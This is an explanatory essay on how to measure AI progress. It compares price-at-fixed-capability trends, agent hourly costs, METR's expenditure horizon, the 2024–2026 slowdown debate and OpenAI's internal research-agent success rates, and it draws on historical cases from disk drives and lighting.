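The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, based on a line fitted through six models. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored higher, cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone give a rate of about 27-fold a year. The 900-fold rate appears to come from extending a seven-month trend to a full year. In those seven months, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same test fell about 60-fold across four models, from $7.50 to $0.12.

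According to a widely quoted figure from Stanford's AI Index, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats it. Both prices also appear in Epoch's data, so the figure is probably not independent confirmation of that data.

Prices per token overstate the savings if newer models use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They took token prices from archived web pages, from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used. They then fitted

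log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*,

where *t* is time and logit(score) is the log odds of the benchmark score. The coefficient β₂ measures how quickly the price changes when the score stays the same. They dropped any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer would have had no reason to choose it.

The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. The software estimate is much less certain because it comes from 21 prices for 19 models, compared with 138 prices for 93 models on the science benchmark, GPQA Diamond. These estimates exclude some models, and including them made the falls smaller by nearly a factor of two. The rate also varied with the score level, from a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores to 31 in the highest.

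Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. As in the worked example, this is compatible with rapidly falling prices at every fixed level of performance, because developers kept using larger models and longer reasoning to achieve previously unattainable scores.

The most recent estimate comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. They also count tokens used, and they let the buyer choose the cheapest model and reasoning setting for each level of performance. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they found that the cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In an example from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a model in OpenAI's o3 series answered GPQA Diamond questions for $0.30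 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its accuracy for $0.0004 each.

The cost per task at a given performance level falls fastest just after that level is first reached. Across the five benchmarks in the report, the decline averages 66 percent a quarter at that point and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut the cost by factors of about 75 and just under 5. A single yearly rate averages over levels of different ages, so it changes with the mix of ages.

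By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year from 2001 to 2025, and the price of lithium-ion batteries fell by a factor of 1.16 a year from 1991 to 2024. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that the other technologies have market prices for fairly uniform products, while "thought" covers many changing services. Their AI data start only in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part of the curve is an extrapolation.

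### Pricing the market as a whole

A price at fixed capability has the advantage over a capability index that it requires only an ordinal scale of ability, because researchers need to know only whether a model reaches the chosen level. The price itself is on a ratio scale. But each capability level has its own price curve, and the curves fall at very different rates.

To get one number for the whole market, researchers have to put a price on differences in ability. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, attempted this with 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Statistical agencies often use a simpler method, a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month. If an old AI model stays at $10 and a much better one enters at $10, a matched-model index shows no change. Zhu instead fitted

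log(price) = α + βθ + δₜ,

where θ is a model's capability, β is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and δₜ is the effect of the month. The month effects trace the price of constant capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year and the quality-adjusted index by about 40 percent, with a confidence interval from 10 to 59 percent. In logarithms, the quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 a year, because rising capability subtracted 0.58 and a slight rise in the average posted price added 0.07. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered the market. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

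Zhu's index falls 40 percent a year, far more slowly than Epoch's estimate of 92 percent, or a factor of 13. Zhu averages over models on sale, while Epoch follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest one, which real users seldom do. Zhu's index also measures the price per token and gives every listing equal weight, however many people use it. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a related index fell 86 percent a year without usage weights and 95 percent with them.

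Zhu's study also gives an example of Lewis's warning about scales. Six of the benchmarks used to connect older and newer models showed patterns consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But the index also depends on the distances between models, and in the version that treats each capability estimate as exact, the yearly price fall shrank from 59 percent to 32 percent.

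It is uncertain even whether the price of a completed task is rising or falling. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then estimated three series ending in July 2026.

| Series begins | Estimated yearly change | 95% interval, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | up 36% | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 | up 120% | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March 2026 | down 38% | −1.45 to +0.62 |

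The sign differs between windows, but every interval includes zero, so the table is not evidence that prices rose and then fell. The statistical methods also differ somewhat across the three series. A more basic problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper because these data cannot establish it. The series include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they do not contradict Epoch's estimate either.

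### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Token counts matter most for agents, systems that work through long tasks using software tools. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks what happens if the cost of reaching a time horizon grows faster than the horizon. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the time the task takes a person. If it costs $20 to run an agent on a task that takes a person two hours, the agent's hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes.

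METR deliberately runs agents well past the point where more spending helps, so its total spending on each model can't answer the question. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots an agent's time horizon against spending, with spending on the horizontal axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of one, and lines further left mean lower hourly costs. The leftmost line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and the point where they touch is what Ord calls its sweet spot.

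At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rise steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long costs around 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour and fails half the time.

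Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to lag further behind METR's trend. The evidence for a trend over time is thin, because it comes from a handful of models and he compared their hourly costs with their horizons, not with their release dates. He also suspects that the chart overstates the costs of OpenAI's models, since METR had estimated those costs from an older model.

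The price series also suggest that any delay may be short. An hourly cost of $350 would fall below $120 in about three months at the 66 percent quarterly decline that Emberson and Roodman found for newly reached levels, and in about five months at their average rate. Those rates come from examination questions and puzzles, so agents' costs may fall more slowly. The delay would keep growing only if the hourly cost of each new record rose faster than market prices could fall.

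### The expenditure horizon

Ord's hourly cost uses human working time to measure what an agent has achieved. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for problems where progress comes in small steps and requires continued spending by humans as well as agents. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve equal improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

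METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The contest's results therefore show how the cost of reaching a fixed capability has fallen. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These records took about 140 hours of work and together produced a 9.8 percent speed-up, which works out to 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled up those estimates to match the interviews. METR's final figure was about 16 hours per 1 percent speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

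Six AI models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for running the model and renting chips. METR repeatedly retested the improvements they claimed. The improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so both models had a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, making training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1 percent.

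Even if an agent beats a human on a $1,000 budget, running it many times does not keep producing similar gains. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once they have found the easy ones, a second run has little left to discover. The agents mostly tried tuning settings, and the contest's maintainer judged that only about 50 to 60 percent of the two best agents' speed-up was worth adopting.

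The dollar figure depends heavily on the estimate of human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Under the lowest assumption, the order of the two models reverses. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion, which the estimate leaves out. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records.

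The expenditure horizon can plot the trajectory only while an agent's returns diminish faster than a human's. If agents keep finding improvements as cheaply as people do, the two curves never cross and the horizon is undefined. METR would then report an agent's cost per 1 percent improvement instead. The experiment tested agents working alone, although researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. The Decoder points out that METR did not test the newest models.

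### Costs that the charts leave out

A chart of score against inference price leaves out the other resources an AI system requires. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, by Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), lists many of them, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, hardware and development time. They objected to the usual plots of performance over time because they encourage researchers to chase records and neglect the resources a user has to give up.

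The cost of human oversight can change the direction of a trend. Suppose that in the worked example a person has to check every result, at $5 each. The old system then costs $600 for 40 completed tasks, or $15 per task, and the new one costs $700 for 80, or $8.75 per task. The cost per completed task, which was flat without checking, now falls by 42 percent because the checker spends less time on failed results.

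Some costs arise once and others with every use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write the total as

*C* + Σ *Cʲ*,

where *C* is the cost of developing the system and *Cʲ* is the cost of applying it for user or application *j*. If development costs $500 million, it adds 50 cents to each of a billion tasks, but $5 to each of 100 million. Training costs for frontier models have been growing 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A developer would need 3.5 times as many paid tasks from each yearly model to keep this share constant, and the price charts do not show whether that is happening.

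A system can also burden people who did not choose it. Companies that replaced telephone staff with automated menus saved on wages, but their customers lost time and got frustrated. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would not count that as an outward movement of the frontier, because one dimension improved while another got worse.

They add that a single user with consistent preferences could combine all these dimensions into one number, the benefits minus the costs, but different users would get different numbers. Drawing a frontier removes the need to choose among users, but each added cost makes the frontier harder to draw.

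### Margins, subsidies and missing prices

Prices also include profit. If running a model costs a provider $1 per task and 80 percent of the price is profit, the customer pays $5. If competition cuts the profit share to 20 percent, the customer pays $1.25, a fourfold drop with no improvement in the technology. The price falls even further if the provider sells below cost to win customers.

The data show signs that prices include a markup over the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among proprietary models in the middle range of GPQA Diamond scores, but no matching drop among open-weight models. Since anyone can run an open-weight model, competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Emberson and Roodman likewise suggest, though they did not test this, that a company that first reaches a new level of performance can charge a premium until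 rivals catch up. Zhu adds that the available data are list prices, and that large customers may pay less.

To estimate the technical part, Gundlach and colleagues divided the price trend for open-weight models by the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about 3 times a year from better algorithms, which they define to include better training data and model designs. That gain is much smaller than the headline figures but still faster than the growth in chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at 49 percent a year since 2023.

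Shrinking profit margins explain one year's fall in price better than a fall over several years. Removing a 90 percent profit share cuts a price tenfold, but a company can do that only once. A fall of 13 times a year adds up to about 2,200 times over three years, so most of the fall must have another cause unless the first prices were almost entirely profit or the latest ones are far below cost. Researchers who want to exclude market conditions can measure arithmetic or energy instead of price, as Desislavov and colleagues did. Buyers care about the price, whatever made it fall.

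Tasks that no system could do before are harder to deal with. A price at fixed capability exists only once an AI system has reached that level, so the series leaves out the change from impossible to expensive. After that, the lowest price found so far can only fall or stay the same. A chart of these prices therefore shows how quickly existing abilities become cheaper, but not how quickly AI systems gain new ones.

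For tasks that people already do, the human price can serve as the earlier price. Ord compares agents with an engineer at $120 an hour, and METR compares them with $2,500 of human work for each 1 percent. A system that does a $240 job for $24 has cut the job's price tenfold on the first day. But there is no human price for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find, or for a task so large that nobody would have paid people to do it.

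## Did progress slow or speed up between 2024 and 2026?

In late 2024 the press reported that larger and larger AI models were bringing disappointing gains. Two years later METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Deep learning may have slowed down and then sped up, but the two claims also use different performance variables, and progress on some of those variables did not slow during this period.

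### The large models that did not appear

Reports of a slowdown began with gaps in the release schedule. By December 2024, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Google had gone more than a year without a new large model, and Anthropic had removed from its website a promise to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, before the end of the year. Both companies kept releasing smaller models. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but that the gain in quality was far smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

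These reports compared new models with people's expectations or with an earlier jump in quality. Saying that one jump is far smaller than another requires at least an interval scale, and quality has no agreed scale.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and improved with scale as expected. It said Anthropic had kept the model in-house to generate training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during training. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. If Sonnet could acquire most of a larger model's abilities, customers would get them for a fifth of the price. Progress would then appear stalled on a chart of the largest model on sale but rapid on a chart of price at fixed capability.

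Outsiders couldn't check either account at the time because the companies kept their loss figures secret. Both could also be true, since a large model can reach the loss that the scaling laws predict and still disappoint people who hoped for a bigger practical difference.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its reception was lukewarm. It was expensive, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. It does better on the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. As Mowshowitz reads the graph, the base models of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same, though GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later, while GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer before releasing either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.5, so the change should not distort the comparison between them.

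Judged by loss, the larger training run worked. GPT-4.5 looked weak next to models with much more post-training, and a base model's loss doesn't measure the effects of post-training. Reviewers had good reason to be unimpressed by GPT-4.5 at its price, but their reaction was poor evidence that pretraining had stopped improving with scale.

### The same years on each variable

The table gives the record of each variable over the period. It uses the figures from the preceding sections.

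| Performance variable | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on OpenAI's code | little change from GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5.2 (late 2025), then a steep fall | stalled, then sped up |
| MMLU score | 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o fourteen months later | slowed near the ceiling |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 score | about 5% in July 2025, 97.6% in September 2026 | rose very fast, then ran out of questions |
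| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.3 points a year before April 2024, 15.5 after; 14 for reasoning models since September 2024 | sped up in 2024, steady since |
| 50% time horizon | doubling every 207 days from 2019; every 89 days from 2024; about every 110 days in the November 2026 estimate | sped up |
| Price at fixed capability | falls about 13-fold a year | much cheaper; change of pace unclear |
| Cost of running frontier models | rose 3- to 18-fold a year | dearer; change of pace unclear |

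Progress sped up in 2026 as measured by OpenAI's loss, but in 2024 as measured by the Epoch index. Much of the difference comes from reasoning models, which raised benchmark scores and time horizons without lowering the loss. Headlines in late 2024 reported a slowdown just after the index had begun to rise faster.

Cost is the least useful variable for this question because the usual estimates give one rate for the whole period, and telling whether prices are falling faster than before requires comparable rates for two periods. The estimates also differ. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* puts the fall in the price of a given level of intelligence at about 40-fold a year, three times the rate that Emberson and Roodman found.

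The faster growth in time horizon might not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending on compute. A developer can scale up a new kind of training very quickly only while it takes a small share of total compute. In a hypothetical case where reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a developer's compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9 percent, but if it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

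METR estimated in November that the time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year. The slowdown had not appeared by then, though the new task suite makes a small change in pace hard to detect.

The answer also depends on the required success rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, observed that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50 percent success but roughly on it at 80 percent. Even the 50 percent result was well within the confidence interval. Todd advised watching Anthropic's internal index most closely, because he thought skill in agentic coding mattered most for starting a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

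### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR soon got to see that index from inside Anthropic. Infobae (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, their access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and agent spending, and about fifteen interviews with key staff.

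On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

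Both estimates depend on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that without them, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in the system card, the technical document accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

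METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports that METR puts the share at about 80 percent, a very uncertain estimate. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and seldom makes advances by itself.

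In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not mean an equally faster company. If AI made half of all research work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the research would take 54 percent of the earlier time, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. So the employees' estimates could be right for many of their tasks even if the company only doubled its pace, but METR's figure doesn't show that they were right.

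METR lists several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look exceptional. But further automation could speed up progress more than the past year suggests. METR saw no strong sign of a bottleneck in the next twelve months, though its view of what might cause one changed several times as more data arrived. La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, adds that METR's team disagreed on some points.

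Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

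Mother Jones also reports criticism of METR's position. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can do such studies only with their cooperation, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. This means outsiders have to rely on the published index results and on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

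### More inputs, or catching up

Another explanation is that Anthropic put more into its research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in spending and other resources. Imas and Garicano do not settle how much AI contributed.

This seems to contradict METR, but training compute is only one input. A company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments, buy more data or spend more on coding agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations, because it is an input and also a measure of how much AI is contributing. If a company doubles its research effort and its models improve twice as fast, research has not become more productive, and the faster progress will last only while the company can pay for the extra effort. If AI is making each researcher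 more productive, better models could speed up progress further.

Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. Suppose the industry's record rises by 14 points a year, and a company improves at the same rate but trails by 7 points. If the company catches up over the next year, it gains 21 points, 1.5 times its usual gain, even though the record has not sped up. Catching up can explain only a temporary burst, because once the company leads, any further acceleration in its index also speeds up the record.

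OpenAI's progress gives some idea of whether the acceleration was general. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the industry's record since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, far short of double. But the two indices use different benchmarks, and the 17 percent figure compares OpenAI with the industry, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence that the two companies accelerated by different amounts.

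The contrast is sharper within OpenAI, where loss fell steeply in 2026 after years of little change, while the index rose only slightly faster than the earlier industry trend. Gains from post-training may have been shrinking just as gains from pretraining returned, or the benchmarks in the index may respond weakly to what better pretraining adds. OpenAI attributes only a minor part of the fall in loss to AI, but reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

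### Agents on real research work

Benchmarks consist of tasks prepared for testing, but OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers give them. Naam uses these data to argue that the popular charts are badly misleading about both the level and growth of AI capability.

Naam estimates that the agents complete 80% of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. By comparison, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. Forecasters also extrapolate horizons from the Epoch index by assuming that five points correspond to one doubling. The resulting 80% horizons are about six to nine hours, which is 33 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. He says the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the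 length of real tasks that agents could complete by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time the researchers count. METR times skilled people who are new to the material, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, or roughly two doublings. At METR's latest rate, AI systems would close the remaining gap in six or seven months.

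Naam replies that horizons on real work are not doubling at METR's rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening. Google has published data for only one period, so this part of the argument depends on OpenAI's data alone.

### Two horizons from one set of results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents working on their own improved at tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completing 23 percent in March and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

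These four numbers can roughly illustrate how the two horizons can separate. With each group placed at its geometric midpoint, 2.83 hours and 5.66 hours, METR's S-shaped curve can be drawn through the two points for each month. The curve is a straight line on a log-odds scale.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
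| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows by only 30 percent, which would mean a doubling about every nineteen months. A writer could use this table to report either rapid progress or near stagnation, depending on which horizon they chose.

Only one of the four horizons, 2.2 hours, falls within the range of task lengths in the data. The other three come from extending the lines to shorter tasks, and the 80% horizons are far outside the range, so even a modest change in one success rate can move them a lot.

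If the October line had kept its March slope and the same 46 percent success on the shorter tasks, success on the longer tasks would have been 30 percent instead of 35, and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16. The agents would have got a much longer 80% horizon by doing worse on long tasks, because extra success on those tasks flattens the line, and a flatter line reaches 80 percent only at a much shorter task length. Some of the apparent stagnation in this illustration may come from forcing a straight line through two points.

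Success rates on tasks shorter than half an hour would be much better evidence for the 80% horizon. The illustration's 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by luck, because Naam raised his to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Those adjustments can make a large difference at the 80 percent level. METR's staff selected the tasks in its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do. If a tenth of the tasks at OpenAI had no solution, an agent would need to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Leaving out the impossible tasks would raise October's 80 percent horizon in the illustration from 16 minutes to 26.

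A slow-growing 80% horizon is still plausible. METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 also showed a clear rise only in the 50% horizon. This pattern would appear if an agent began to complete long tasks it used to fail at but still made occasional mistakes on short ones. That would be a much bigger improvement for users who can recognise a failed result than for those who can't.

### Which tasks the researchers handed over

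Success rates also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, also lists 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building environments for training and testing models. It includes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved.

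Such a change could raise or lower the averages. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, the rates above would give an average of 52 percent. If monitoring rose to 70 percent of the tasks, the average would rise to 63 percent with no improvement in the agents. But researchers may respond to better agents by giving them harder work, in which case the averages understate the improvement. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post, published in September, reports that researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks.

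The scoring method adds more uncertainty, because an AI agent classified researchers' sessions for that post as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The November report's success rate is for agents working on their own, so joining the two series into one curve would be misleading.

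Agents' success rates have risen along with spending on them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The tenth of researchers who used agents most passed $23,000 a day. OpenAI has not published how many tasks the agents completed, so the cost per completed task may have risen or fallen.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its compute. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the headcount answer would mean that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic and far below the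 12-fold gains in the Slack polls. The figure would be lower if larger teams produce less per person, as they often do, and it rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade.

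## What could justify choosing one variable

OpenAI's agents improved quickly or hardly at all at the company's own research tasks in 2026, depending on whether the horizon is measured at 50 or 80 percent success. A writer could choose the threshold that supports what they already believe about the pace of AI progress. An honest choice needs a reason that does not depend on the shape of the resulting curve.

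Most people who make arguments about AI progress choose a performance variable for one of four reasons, though they seldom state which. The variable may be the one engineers work to improve, the one users pay for, the one that stays comparable when methods change, or the one with the most regular trend. Older technologies are a good test of these reasons because we know how those technologies later developed.

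### What engineers steer by

A trajectory exists because engineers spend years on the same few problems. Companies keep the designs that do well on the variable engineers are trying to improve, so that variable helps cause the trajectory as well as describe it. This is a reason to choose cross-entropy loss for deep learning, at least for pretraining. For post-training, it is a reason to choose the share of tasks that pass an automatic check, because training often rewards passing such checks.

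The history of disk drives shows the risk of relying on this. In the 1970s the makers of 14-inch drives competed mainly on capacity and cost per megabyte. Their main customers built mainframe computers and wanted more storage for less money. In 1979 IBM and six other companies introduced eight-inch drives. According to the Computer History Museum's *1979*, models holding 10 to 40 megabytes were popular with users of minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes, even though a megabyte at first cost more than on the older drives. A year later Seagate introduced a 5.25-inch drive for personal computers, where size and power consumption mattered even more.

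The eight-inch disk drive was much smaller than the 14-inch drive but worse on cost per megabyte. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made disk drives his main example of disruptive innovation. According to Basnet and Magee's summary of his idea in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), a disruptive product starts in a niche whose buyers have different requirements, then improves rapidly towards what other buyers need. An engineer who judged drives by capacity in 1979 would have understood the progress of 14-inch drives but missed the industry's move to smaller ones.

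IBM dominated the mainframe market and was also among the first to sell the smaller drives, which does not fit the popular story that established companies fail to notice the new product. A new technology also does not always replace the old one for good. Rival technologies often coexist, and their performance curves can cross several times.

Something similar happened in deep learning between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved but its products got much better at mathematics and programming. The engineers knew this, since many of them had moved to post-training. The variable that engineers use to guide their work can change within a few years, and an outsider who keeps plotting the old one may not notice.

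### What users pay for

People build technology to be useful to someone, and a company that improves a quantity nobody wants will eventually run out of money. This is a good reason to choose a variable that buyers care about. For deep learning, it favours the price of a fixed level of performance or the cost of a completed task.

The economist William Nordhaus showed with lighting how much the choice can matter. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kilograms of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The fire lasted three hours. An eggcup of oil burned all day, and more brightly. Measurements like these let him calculate the price of light itself, in lumen-hours. (A lumen is a unit of light output that takes account of the eye's sensitivity to different colours, and a lumen-hour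 is one lumen for one hour.)

Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* lists some of his efficiency figures. The last column converts them into the energy needed for 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more than a traditional 60-watt bulb produces in an hour.

| Light source | Lumens per watt | Watt-hours for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 | 16,750 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 | 9,911 |
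| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 | 4,058 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 385 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 | 15 |

Suppose electricity had cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour throughout. The electricity for 1,000 lumen-hours would have cost 3.8 cents in 1883, 0.7 cents in 1990 and 0.15 cents with a fluorescent bulb. A statistician who followed the price of electricity would have reported no change, although the electricity for the same amount of light had become 26 times cheaper.

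Ordinary price indexes make roughly this mistake because they track the prices of the things people buy to get light. Nordhaus (1994) concluded in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that these indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. If such an index showed the price tripling, the true price would have fallen by a factor of 300 to 533.

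Like the price of electricity, the price per token is the price of an input to a service, and it doesn't measure how much service the buyer gets.

Light is an unusually easy case because most people who light a room want much the same thing. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, Donald MacKenzie (1996) insists that anyone who calls a technology the best should answer "Best for whom?" In his example, supercomputer customers such as nuclear weapons laboratories, code breakers and weather bureaus all wanted a fast machine, but they differed subtly over what "fast" meant. A computer can be fast at long, regular calculations and slow at programs that branch often.

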